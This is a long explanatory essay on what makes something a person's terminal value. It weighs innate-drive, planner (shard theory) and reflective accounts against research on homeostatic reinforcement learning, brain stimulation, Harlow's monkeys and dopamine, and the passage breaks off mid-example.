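# What Humans Ultimately Value: Innate Drives, Reflective Equilibrium and Idealised Preferences

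## The question and the terms it needs

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something she values because it leads to something else she values. Antibiotics have instrumental value, since nobody wants them apart from what they cure. The usual candidates for terminal values are pleasure, the welfare of one's children, the end of injustice and, for some people, the success of a sports team.

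It is much harder to say what makes something terminal for a particular person. On one account, her terminal values are whatever satisfies her innate drives, such as hunger or the avoidance of pain. On another, they are what the planning part of her mind works for. Other philosophers identify them with what she would value in reflective equilibrium, the state she reaches when she has revised her particular judgements and general principles in light of each other until they fit together. Others identify them with what she would want if she were better informed, calmer and more imaginative.

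### Means, ends and a test

Hume gave the classic illustration in 1751, in *An enquiry concerning the principles of morals*. He imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might also say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, where the questions stop again. Hume thought they had to stop somewhere, because one thing cannot be wanted for the sake of another for ever. His argument implies that each chain of reasons has an end, but not that all chains have the same one. Hume himself thought people want virtue for its own sake, as well as pleasure and the absence of pain.

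*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives a more everyday example of such a chain. Someone wants chocolate, so she wants to get to the supermarket, so she wants to get into the car, so she puts the car keys in her pocket. When she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, she takes the keys back out. The keys and the car haven't changed, but she valued them as a way to get chocolate, and they no longer serve that purpose.

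That suggests testing whether the person would still want the thing if it led to nothing else. Greenberg (2018) applied this test to money in *Intrinsic Values*. If hyperinflation left money unable to buy anything, most people would stop caring about banknotes, so money fails. A wonderful experience passes, since it would be odd to ask what else the person got out of it. The test is easy to get wrong, though. In Greenberg's example, a person may imagine a pile of gold coins that she can't spend and still, without noticing, picture the gold statue of herself that she could make from them.

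It can also go wrong in the other direction. A man wants to save his sister's life, but he would not do it if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. His wish depends on consequences after all, and on a strict wording of the test his sister's life would come out as a mere means. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* deals with this by setting out how an ideal decision-maker would score an action *a*:

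EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over every possible outcome *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is its utility, or how much the decision-maker values it. Terminal values are part of U. The sister's survival adds to the utility of any outcome that contains it, and the loss of the Earth subtracts far more, so the brother can value her life for its own sake and still refuse to save her. Instrumental values depend on P as well. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her, but U would not change. A safer form of the test is therefore to ask whether, of two outcomes that are otherwise the same, the person prefers the one that contains the thing.

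Human wants don't divide neatly into means and ends. English uses the word "want" both for an end, such as saving a sister, and for a means, such as giving her an injection. The same thing can also be both. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he sleeps badly when the child is unhappy. Some cases are neither. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, pointed out that a two-mile run is not exactly a means to getting some exercise, because the run *is* the exercise.

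Philosophers more often write "intrinsic" or "final" than "terminal". In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) discuss the case for separating intrinsic from final value. On this distinction, a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. Terminal value is closer to final value.

### Drive, desire, preference, value, endorsement

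An innate drive is an inborn source of motivation that works without learning. A desire is a state of mind directed at some state of affairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A preference is a comparison, so a person can prefer one dentist to another without desiring to see either. Endorsement is a person's considered approval of one of her own desires or aims.

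The word "value" is ambiguous. Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, proposed that people find their values by imagining things and noticing which ones feel "yummy". One reader replied that this describes desires better than values. Another said that helping sick friends is a value they have considered and endorse, yet they find the thought of buying a friend's groceries and driving them over mostly annoying. The errand could be a tiresome means to something this reader does warm to, the friend's recovery, so the example doesn't quite refute the proposal. But it shows that two people can agree on every fact about someone's feelings and convictions and still disagree about what her values are.

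Endorsement doesn't identify terminal values by itself either. Philosophers often explain endorsement through second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who wants to yell at a drunk in the street but also wants not to act on that desire, because the drunk might throw rocks at the window. This second-order desire is only a means of keeping the window intact.

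### The doctor

A doctor smokes but wishes she did not want to. She entered medicine to win her father's approval and now loves the work. After reading an argument about what the well-off owe the poor, she gives a tenth of her income to strangers abroad. Which of these are her terminal values?

The descriptions need sharpening first. If smoking is in the running, the candidate is presumably the pleasure or relief and not the cigarette. Giving away money is a means, and what she might value for its own sake is the strangers' welfare. With that understood, the likely answers are these:

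| What makes something her value | Smoking | Medicine | The strangers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| It satisfies an innate drive | Yes, as relief | Only through rewards such as approval | Only through rewards such as approval |
| Her planning serves it | Not if she is working to quit | Yes | Yes, while she budgets for it |
| She would hold to it in reflective equilibrium | Probably not | Probably | If the argument fits her other judgements |
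| An idealised version of her would want it | Probably not | Probably | If the argument would still move her, fully informed |

Rows can agree only because of the details of the example. Suppose the doctor has never tried to quit and plans her breaks around her cigarettes. Her planning now serves the habit, while her considered judgement is as much against it as before. Versions of a single account can also differ. According to *Broad Picture of Human Values*, one source of the planner account, a person has a single terminal value, which is to satisfy the many dispositions she has learned. An addiction is one such disposition, and she may plan to get rid of it because she does not value having it. On that version, medicine and the strangers would matter because her dispositions favour them, and neither would be the ultimate end.

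### Causes, values and welfare

Three questions about the doctor are easy to confuse: what caused her to want these things, what makes any of them her value, and what is good for her. A reader of the forum post *Outline of Possible Sources of Values* complained of a similar confusion in the phrase "source of values", which can mean how people discover values, the facts that make claims about value true, or what causes people to value things. As the reader said, these three need not be the same.

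Her father's approval explains how she came to medicine, but not whether she now values it for its own sake. Schmidtz discussed a very similar case, a surgeon named Kate, and separated the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. As a teenager, Kate chose surgery because she wanted to settle on some career. She may now pursue surgery for its own sake. If she pursued it purely for prestige, she would lose her reason to go on when she stopped caring about prestige.

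Schmidtz argued that the reason for choosing an end need not remain the reason for pursuing it. The two are plainly conceivable apart, so if they always had to match, that would be a fact about human psychology, and he thought it an implausible one. Someone who cultivated a love of writing to get a university job may well want to write after retiring. Similarly, if the doctor's father died and she went on working with the same pleasure, she would no longer be working for his approval. Medicine might still be a means to something else, such as her salary or her standing among colleagues, so she would also have to imagine working without those to tell whether she valued it for its own sake.

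The post *Contra hard moral anti-realism* infers what values are from how they arise. It claims that values "originate as (thus are)" simplified versions of rules of thumb that reliably make experience feel better in the long run. This account of their origin may be right, but the inference also requires that a value remains whatever it began as, and Kate's case is a reason to doubt that.

Welfare is also distinct from value. Barrett notes in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that many of the things a person desires seem to lie outside her own welfare. A parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. The doctor may care about strangers whose recovery she will never hear of, and it is hard to see how their recovery makes her own life better. Conversely, giving up cigarettes would be good for her even in a year when she didn't care about her health.

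What is good for a person also differs from what is simply good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a villain whose health is good for him, though one might deny that his being healthy is a good thing. In the philosopher G. E. Moore's "isolation test", we consider whether something would be good if it existed entirely alone. This is a test for impersonal goodness, although it resembles one for terminal values. The doctor could use it to conclude that beauty is good without learning whether she values it.

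The four accounts each try to say what makes something a person's value. All of them use evidence about causes, namely how brains learn from reward, how people plan, and how their judgements shift when they learn more or calm down. These findings bear on the doctor's values only if combined with a claim about which of those processes counts, and the accounts disagree about that claim.

### Discovering a value or making it one

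Suppose the doctor, rested and well informed, would not want to smoke. On the evidential reading, her calm answer is a good clue to what she already values, because the craving is not distorting her view. On the constitutive reading, the calm answer *makes* it the case that smoking is not among her values. Only on the evidential reading can the answer be wrong, as a blurred photo finish can show the wrong winner of a race that is already decided. On the constitutive reading, there is no earlier fact for the answer to get wrong, just as a fair lottery has no winner until the draw.

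It matters which reading a writer intends, but writers do not always say. In a heading of one essay, Wentworth writes that the feeling of yumminess "measures" a person's values, which is the evidential reading. In the summary, Wentworth writes that values roughly *are* that feeling, which is the constitutive reading. When a reader pressed the point, Wentworth replied that values are, loosely, the things in the world that trigger the feeling, and definitely not the feeling itself.

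On the evidential reading, we can check a procedure for finding someone's values against those values and improve it. The constitutive reading leaves no separate values to check it against, so the choice of procedure determines what the person's values are.

### Why watching and asking are not enough

The doctor's conduct is not enough to show what she values. She might buy cigarettes because she values the pleasure or because she is giving in to a craving she disowns. Her monthly payments could likewise come from concern for the recipients or from a wish to feel less guilty.

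Philosophers who tried to define desire by behaviour ran into the same difficulty. If desiring something were just being disposed to bring it about, a woman with a stutter would desire to stutter. Adding the person's beliefs to the definition helps, but not with a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and the belief itself disposes her to serve that way, even though she does not desire the double fault. Some apparent desires, such as the wish never to have been born, have no matching behaviour. More generally, a formal proof shows that we cannot infer a person's preferences from her behaviour without assumptions about how rational she is.

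Greenberg surveyed people in the United States about 60 possible intrinsic values. 74% counted their own happiness as an intrinsic value, 60% counted humans being kind to each other, and 49% counted people suffering less. Greenberg tried to screen out respondents who had misunderstood what an intrinsic value is, but still advised treating the results with great caution.

Some people probably have a motive for misreporting what they value. Greenberg didn't believe people who said that they cultivate friendships because friends help them improve the world, or that they have fun so as not to burn out. He suspected that they had several intrinsic values, but that their friends or their philosophy approved of only one or two, so they justified the rest as means to those. Greenberg admitted to a version of this mistake. He once thought that happiness and the absence of suffering were the only things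 he valued for the world at large, but later added true belief and not doing great harm while helping.

The doctor's giving is open to this doubt. An argument convinced her that she *ought* to care about distant strangers, and she may report that conclusion as though it were a discovery about herself. Greenberg held that accepting such a conclusion does not immediately change what a person values, because her values are an empirical fact about her brain. That is plausible, but it assumes a particular view of what values are. Someone who thinks that a person's values are what she would accept on reflection could reply that the argument helped make the strangers' welfare one of the doctor's values.

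A better view of the brain would not remove the need to choose either. Recent work on decision-making suggests that brains may represent both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), argues that identifying value with either of them is incomplete. Even a scan that measured both signals perfectly would leave open whether the doctor values the relief she gets from a cigarette or her brain only rewards it.

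## Values as the satisfaction of innate drives

Newborn babies dislike pain and want milk before they have learned to want anything else. Someone who explains values by such innate drives might make only the weak claim that all of a person's wants grew out of these drives, directly or through learning. The strong claim is that a person ultimately wants only to satisfy these drives, and wants everything else as a means to that. The weak claim can be true even if the strong one is false. For example, a child might first love her mother because her mother feeds her, and later love her whether or not there is any food.

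Most mid-century psychologists accepted the weak claim, with a very short list of drives. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) described the usual view that the basic motives are hunger, thirst, elimination, pain and sex, and that people learn love from its association with these. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who writes about the brain, also accepts the weak claim, but his list of drives is much longer. In *Valence & Normativity*, he traces all motivation back to innate drives but warns readers not to mistake the drives for terminal goals.

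Fewer people defend the strong claim outright. The drive-reduction theorists came close, because they thought of reward as relief from an unpleasant state. The philosopher John Richardson attributes a version of the claim to Nietzsche. On Richardson's reading, which Katsafanas discusses in *Value, Affect, Drive*, a person's most influential values are the ends of her drives.

### Hull's theory and its modern form

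The American psychologist Clark Hull set out drive-reduction theory in 1943. In this theory, a bodily lack, such as a shortage of water, produces a drive that makes the animal act. When drinking reduces the drive, the animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the drink. As Berridge (2018) recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, theorists usually thought of the drive as unpleasant, so they saw its removal as the reward.

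Hull's theory could not easily explain behaviour that comes before any deficit, such as when animals eat before their reserves run down or shiver at a signal that cold is coming. It also left unclear why anyone would work for money, which reduces no drive by itself. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) tried to repair the theory with reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent learns from reward which actions to take. Reinforcement learning normally takes rewards as given, but they derived rewards from the state of the body.

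Each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood glucose, has a set point h\*ᵢ, which is its ideal level, and a current level hᵢ. Drive measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h\*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H is the state of the body, the sum runs over all the variables, and the constants n and m control how steeply drive rises. If an outcome changes the state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

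r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose there is only one variable, with n = 4 and m = 2, so that D is the square of the deviation. A meal raises the variable by one unit. If the animal starts 4 units below the set point, D falls from 16 to 9 and the meal is worth 7. If it starts 2 units below, D falls from 4 to 1 and the same meal is worth 3. At the set point, the meal raises D from 0 to 1, so it is worth −1 and acts as a punishment.

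Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1, which gives the formula some realistic consequences. One is that food is worth more to a hungrier animal, as in the example. Another is that needs compete. If the animal that is 4 units short of food is also 4 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 4.3. The animal also avoids risk. At a deviation of 4, a double meal is worth 12, so a certain single meal worth 7 beats an even chance of a double meal or nothing. (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, print the condition as m > n > 1. This looks like a slip, since it would make food worth less to a hungrier animal.)

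Their main theorem connects reward to bodily stability. Animals discount the future, so let each step of delay multiply a reward by γ, a number below 1. Then for any path that ends at the set point:

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so the path with the most reward is the one with the least deviation. Without discounting (γ = 1), however, every path to the set point earns a total reward of D₀, even one that nearly kills the animal.

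The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm up in advance, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do the same.

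None of this establishes the strong claim. The theorem shows that the same behaviour earns the most reward and keeps the body most stable, but not that the animal wants either. An animal that wanted food when hungry and water when thirsty, with no further aim, could behave in exactly the same way.

### How value spreads to people and ideas

A career in medicine does not directly satisfy an innate drive in the way that food corrects low blood glucose. The weak claim can cover such a career only if value passes from the things that satisfy drives to other things. Reinforcement learning describes how this could happen.

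Suppose a bell always comes just before the meal that is worth 7. At first the animal expects nothing from the bell, and after each pairing it moves its estimate halfway towards the value of what followed. The bell's value goes from 0 to 3.5, then 5.25, then 6.125, and so on towards 7. If a light regularly comes before the bell, the light gains value from the bell, although it is two steps away from food. Money could acquire value in the same way.

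In Byrnes's model, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another assigns each one a valence, a running assessment of how attractive or aversive it is. If the thought "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, the person will probably get up. If it has negative valence, another thought replaces it, probably one that involves staying in bed.

An innate drive can set a thought's valence directly, as when a hungry person starts eating. Otherwise the brain guesses the valence from that of similar past thoughts, and acts on the guess. Byrnes thinks the drives are circuits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that there are probably hundreds of them. They include a drive to feel liked or admired, and others behind compassion, revenge and guilt.

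These guesses let value spread far from its original source. If opening Twitter often leads straight to a "like" notification, opening Twitter becomes attractive. This can also happen through thought alone, because a thought that keeps leading to another takes on some of the second thought's valence. A person considering going to the gym may alternate between thinking about keeping her New Year's resolution and thinking about the noise and cold. The resolution then becomes a little less appealing and the noise a little less unpleasant.

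On this account, arguments can also change what people want, but only if they connect with something the listener already cares about. Byrnes imagines telling someone that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd. The listener has no reason to care about that, but an argument that some principle would bring justice to the oppressed can persuade people, because most of them already find that idea attractive.

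The details are speculative. Byrnes proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted sum of the valences of its parts, which would explain how people can assess plans they have never encountered. But people can enjoy the thought of a hated enemy's defeat, even though the enemy is part of that thought. In a passage rewritten in June 2026, Byrnes attributes such cases to innate drives that override the learned guess about a thought's valence, but is unsure exactly what is going on.

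If this picture is broadly right, it counts against the strong claim. An innate drive, as Byrnes describes it, is a mechanism that emits a signal in certain situations. Goals such as getting out of debt consist of concepts that a person learned during her life. Someone who wants to be free of debt is thinking about money and creditors, and may have no idea that she has a hypothalamus. (Shard theory also treats values as things that people learn from reward and not as desires for reward.)

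The problem with the weak claim is instead that it is hard to name a want it couldn't explain, since it allows hundreds of drives and chains of association of any length. The best reason to believe it is that learning from reward has to start with something we find rewarding without having learned to. But we can't infer from this what the starting points are, and Hull's short list of bodily needs turned out to be wrong.

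### Rewards that meet no need

Rats drink more of a saccharin solution than of water, and they will run a maze or press a bar to get it. In 1950, the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that saccharin could serve as the reward in learning experiments with hungry rats. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no calories and passes through the body chemically unchanged, so it should not be rewarding if reward is the reduction of a bodily need.

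Sheffield and Roby argued that the sweet taste must be a reward in its own right. A defender of Hull could answer that the rats had learned to associate sweetness with food. But that learned value should fade once the sweetness stops bringing calories, and Sheffield and Roby argued that it had not faded as it should have. In a later experiment, rats had access to saccharin for 165 consecutive days, and their preference for it did not decline.

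Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone made animals prefer a substance and consume more of it, but that taste was a much weaker reinforcer without nutritional value. Over time, the animals worked harder for sucrose but not for the substance without nutritional value.

Experimenters have also fed animals without letting them taste the food. In some of the studies Berridge reviews, rats that could press a bar to send nutrients straight into their stomachs never learned to do it. In the more successful studies, they got only about 30% of their normal calories this way. Dogs that received a full day's calories intravenously kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

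Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal can't wait for digestion to find out how much a meal has helped it, so it estimates the benefit from taste and smell. On their account, saccharin rewards the animal because its taste leads to an overestimate, and food delivered through a tube doesn't because the animal can't taste or smell it. This is a reasonable repair, but it changes the theory, because the animal is now rewarded by the *apparent* reduction of a need.

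For very palatable foods, they also added to the reward a term T that does not depend on drive. If T = 2 in the earlier example, a meal at the set point is worth 1 instead of −1, and the animal keeps eating. This matches how people eat ice cream when they are already full, but it means that some reward in this model isn't drive reduction.

Experiments on electrical brain stimulation in rats posed a more serious problem for Hull. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds used a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat moving around an open field, and the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats able to deliver the current themselves pressed a lever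 again and again for nothing but a brief pulse. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* notes that the pulse reinforced pressing about as well as natural rewards do. In another early experiment, stimulation had motivational effects at 47 of 76 electrodes scattered through the brain, with rats seeking it at 36 and avoiding it at 11.

Research in the 1960s made it hard to believe that the current imitated the effect of a reduced drive. When experimenters switched on the same kind of electrode without requiring the rats to do any work, the rats suddenly began to eat, drink, mate or look after young. On Hull's theory, an electrode that increases hunger should be a punishment, and a rewarding one should make a rat stop eating. Berridge considers this perhaps the most compelling piece of evidence against drive theories.

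Harlow tested whether love grows out of feeding. He gave each of eight newborn macaques two artificial mothers, both warm. One was bare wire mesh, and the other was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. The cloth mother supplied the milk for four of the infants, and the wire mother supplied it for the other four. If affection comes from association with food, each infant should have become attached to the mother that fed it.

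Instead, both groups favoured the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing. The infants fed by the wire mother became less responsive to her as they got older, even though they had more and more chances to associate her with milk. When Harlow frightened the infants with a moving toy bear, they sought the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. In a strange room, the cloth mother's presence halved their emotional distress scores.

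Eight monkeys is a small sample, and none of them had a real mother, but the results are strong evidence against the view Harlow was attacking. They do not refute the weak claim, because its defenders can add the comfort of contact to the list of innate drives. But if psychologists could add a drive whenever an animal wanted something new, it would become trivially true that animals want what satisfies their drives. A new drive needs some independent support, such as an early appearance or its own brain circuit. Contact comfort has some, since Harlow saw monkeys respond to cloth pads when they were one day old.

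### Wanting without liking

Many neuroscientists once thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge mostly believed this too, until his own experiments suggested otherwise. His group measured pleasure by watching rats' faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer sought food, but they reacted to sweetness as positively as before. Conversely, stimulating dopamine release with an electrode made rats eat avidly without increasing their signs of pleasure.

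Later studies found a similar split in people. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced how much people said they wanted more of a food or drug, but not how much they said they liked it. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and 15% or more of the patients who take them develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping. These patients do not seem to get more pleasure from what they pursue. Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this pull, which cues tend to trigger, from an ordinary desire for a goal.

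Mike Robinson and Berridge showed how quickly a bodily need can change what attracts an animal. They trained rats to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea in their mouths whenever a metal lever appeared. The rats found the water disgusting and learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that drained their bodies of sodium overnight. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled and licked it before they had tasted the salt again.

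The experiment works because the rats' need for salt was new. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that laboratory rats, like people with modern diets, almost never run short of sodium. These rats therefore had no memory of salt as a relief, and had learned only that something nasty followed the lever. Their attraction to it can't have come from a stored record of past satisfaction, as the bell's value did in the earlier example. Their brains must have combined what they had learned with their current need. Keramati and Gutkin's theory can accommodate this if the animal predicts what it will receive and then calculates the reward from its body's current state.

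Recordings from dopamine neurons fit this explanation. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a 2019 study, a salty solution lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below baseline under normal conditions. After sodium depletion, the same solution produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did.

### What counts as satisfaction

In ordinary eating, a person meets a need, feels pleasure and does what she feels drawn to do, all at the same time. The experiments show that these can occur separately. A dog on an intravenous drip meets its need for calories without tasting anything. A rat drinking saccharin tastes sweetness without getting calories. A Parkinson's patient who can't stop gambling acts on an urge that meets no bodily need and apparently brings no extra pleasure.

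Anyone making the strong claim therefore has to specify which of these things people ultimately want. If people want their needs met, the rats should have worked hard for nutrients through the tube, and a person should be indifferent between dinner and an equally nourishing drip. If people want pleasure, the claim becomes a form of hedonism, which thought experiments about an "experience machine" and psychological experiments on altruism test more directly. If people want to do whatever they feel pulled towards, an addict's worst compulsion is her clearest value. I don't think many people who find the strong claim attractive have this last version in mind, but it fits self-stimulation best.

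### Longer lists of inborn needs

Hull's critics often objected to his choice of drives rather than to the idea of a list. Harlow mentions adult monkeys that opened a door hour after hour just to look outside their box. Keramati and Gutkin admit that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a key challenge.

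Yoshida and colleagues report some progress on this. They cite a 2025 *Nature* study that identified a circuit in the hypothalamus of mice that regulates social contact, and they suggest that the brain may keep such contact near a set point, much as it does with food. They also cite a proposal that the financial goals people set themselves work like set points. That may be a good model of saving, but it does little to support the strong claim. A person who decides she needs $500,000 to retire has chosen the set point herself, presumably because of other things she wants.

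The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which has the best-known list of inborn *psychological* needs: autonomy (acting from one's own will and not under pressure), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (closeness to other people). Deci and Ryan describe these as conditions that people need to thrive, whether or not they care about them. They don't think of the needs as deficits that feel unpleasant until they are filled.

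That makes the theory a poor basis for the strong claim, even though it is about innate needs. Deci and Ryan gave the example of a man who plays the piano after work and loses himself in the music. He would not enjoy it if someone forced him to play or if the piece were far too hard for him, so his enjoyment depends on autonomy and competence. But he plays because the music interests him, not in order to feel autonomous and competent.

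### Drives that evaluate

A person with a Nietzschean drive acts to express it, not to quieten it as Hull's animal does. Katsafanas distinguishes the aim of a drive, a characteristic kind of activity, from its objects, which are only occasions for that activity. An enemy, a punching bag or a video game can be an object of the aggressive drive, but reaching one doesn't end the drive, and the person soon looks for another. A headache sufferer's desire for an aspirin, by contrast, goes away when she takes one.

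Such a drive also affects how a person sees the world. When the sex drive is active, she notices possible partners, and a bar or a conversation looks like an opportunity or an obstacle. Katsafanas calls this pattern of feelings and perceptions an "affective orientation". It helps explain why Nietzsche wrote that drives contain evaluations. Whoever has the drive experiences its aim as worth pursuing before she has made any judgement about it.

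Richardson went further and identified a drive's value with the outcome it tends towards by different routes as circumstances change. Katsafanas objects that an alcoholic's craving fits this description. If the bar is closed, the craving leads him to a party instead. Yet if he is fighting his addiction and finds it reprehensible, he hardly seems to *value* alcohol. Richardson could say that the man values it unreflectively, but he would still have to explain why a craving should count as a value.

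Katsafanas proposes instead that a person values something if and only if a drive gives her a positive affective orientation towards it and she does not disapprove of that orientation. Requiring a drive rules out passing enthusiasms, such as an afternoon's interest in skydiving. Katsafanas requires only the absence of disapproval, rather than approval, because Nietzsche thought that people can have values they are unaware of.

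This is a better account of values than Richardson's, but it gives up the strong claim that satisfying a drive is enough to make something a value, since the person's disapproval of the drive can prevent this. A Nietzschean might answer that the disapproval comes from another drive. That could be true, but it would not explain why the disapproving drive takes precedence.

### The doctor's drives

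The weak claim fits all three of the doctor's wants. She smokes because nicotine acts on the brain's reward system, her love of medicine began with her wish for her father's approval, and her giving plausibly draws on compassion. But because it fits them equally, we can't use the claim to identify which of them are terminal.

The strong claim's answers depend on what satisfaction means. A cigarette relieves a discomfort that earlier cigarettes helped to create, so it meets a need only in an odd sense. The smoker may not enjoy it much either. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson argue that addiction is essentially excessive "wanting", which can grow without any increase in pleasure. If satisfaction means acting on an urge, smoking is among the smoker's values, even if she strongly wishes it weren't.

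Medicine does better, since it can give her pleasure, approval and a sense of competence. But on the strong claim, she ultimately wants those feelings, and her patients are a means to them. The claim also rules out the strangers' welfare as one of her terminal values, because she will never hear of their recovery and so it can't satisfy any of her drives. Only her belief that she has helped could do that.

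Katsafanas's account gives a more believable list. Medicine stays on it, and so does the strangers' welfare if the argument she read engaged a lasting compassion, but not if she merely accepted its conclusion. Smoking comes off because she disapproves of her craving, not because quitting would satisfy an innate drive such as the drive to be admired, though her disapproval may come from such a drive.

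## Values as what the planning part of the mind works for

The doctor can crave a cigarette and disapprove of the craving, but she can also plan around it. She can foresee that she will want one after a bad shift and arrange to go home with a colleague who doesn't smoke. To do this, she has to imagine several possible evenings, compare them and act on the comparison. On the planner account, her terminal values are whatever this kind of planning ultimately serves.

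Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, published an explicit version of the account in 2022. People's wants contradict each other and vary with age and culture, yet people also seem to pursue something stable, which Ruthenis loosely calls flourishing. To explain this, Ruthenis proposed that the conflicting wants and the stable aim belong to different parts of the mind.

### How reward builds shards

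Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022, when Turner was a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A shard is a learned disposition to steer towards certain outcomes in certain contexts, because doing so led to reward in the past. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile, which activates the reward centre in her brain. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a friendship shard, which influences what she does when friends are involved.

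Meanwhile, the brain also learns a world-model, its picture of what exists and what leads to what. The earliest shards are close to reflexes. A child sees a lollipop and grabs it. Once the child can represent a lollipop in the next room, the same shard can favour going there to get it. Years later it could favour a salaried career, because the salary would buy lollipops. The shard may still be very simple, because most of the complexity is in the world-model.

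Shards often favour incompatible actions, and Pope and Turner describe them as "bidding" for plans. Something similar happens in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. Different regions of its brain specialise in behaviours such as tracking prey or fleeing, and each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, which allows the behaviour with the strongest signal.

Innate drives help determine which events are rewarding, but shards are learned, so two people with the same drives could have very different shards.

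One reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable, which seems odd if experience creates them. The reply was that mathematical skill is heritable too, although evolution probably did not encode it in the genome. Genes may affect what people learn by changing how their brains learn. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because finding that a value is heritable no longer counts against the theory.

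### The planner and its one aim

Ruthenis thinks shards alone can't explain how fast people change. Someone who has given to local causes all her life may stop after hearing an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Any utilitarian shard would be far too new to outweigh the old shard behind her local giving. Similarly, someone trapped in a totalitarian state might work out which values the authorities want to see and display only those. In both cases a deliberate process seems to devise a new policy and carry it out.

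This process is the planner. Ruthenis leaves open how the brain implements it. It might be a separate mechanism that proposes steps and gradually learns which ones the shards reject, or a group of sophisticated shards that specialise in making plans. In either case it looks for the plan that does best by the shards as a whole. We can write the score of a plan *p* as:

score(*p*) = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(*p*)

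The sum runs over all the shards, sᵢ(*p*) is how well the plan suits shard *i*, and wᵢ is the weight of that shard.

Ruthenis also claims, more boldly, that a person *is* this planner, and that the planner's only terminal value is to satisfy the weighted preferences of its shards. Suppose a woman loses her religious faith. Many of her shards concerned God and no longer have anything to act on. On this view her terminal value has not changed, because she is still looking for a life that satisfies the shards she has, perhaps by seeking spiritual fulfilment elsewhere.

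Another reader doubted that the second claim makes sense, and gave the example of a simple control mechanism that moves a person's muscles in whatever way her liking for cupcakes favours. It would be strange to say that the mechanism's actual aim is to satisfy whatever liking we connect to it, so that swapping cupcakes for strawberries would make no difference, but also strange to say that it aims only at cupcakes. The reader concluded that looking for one "actual" terminal value was a mistake.

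Ruthenis replied that the claim is a specific prediction about the brain. Anyone who could read the mind's algorithm could check whether it contains a distinct planner that refers to the shards in place of a fixed goal. That makes the claim about the mechanism testable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Two people could agree on every detail of the mechanism and still disagree about whether the planner values satisfying its shards or values the friends and careers that the shards favour.

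### Turning a reflex into a value

The planner can't simply add up the shards' goals, because many shards are just reflexes, or habits that make sense only in one setting. Ruthenis says that the planner has to interpret them. When a woman who likes winning plays chess, she has to work out that she should try to checkmate her opponent. Someone who grew up with strict moral rules may treat the rules themselves as values, or she may decide that they were only ever rough guides to making people happy, and become a utilitarian.

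The choice of interpretation can reverse a decision. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go camping. Her friendship shard gives the trip +5 and her taste for adventure gives it +3, but her fear of spiders gives it −9. Staying at home scores +2.

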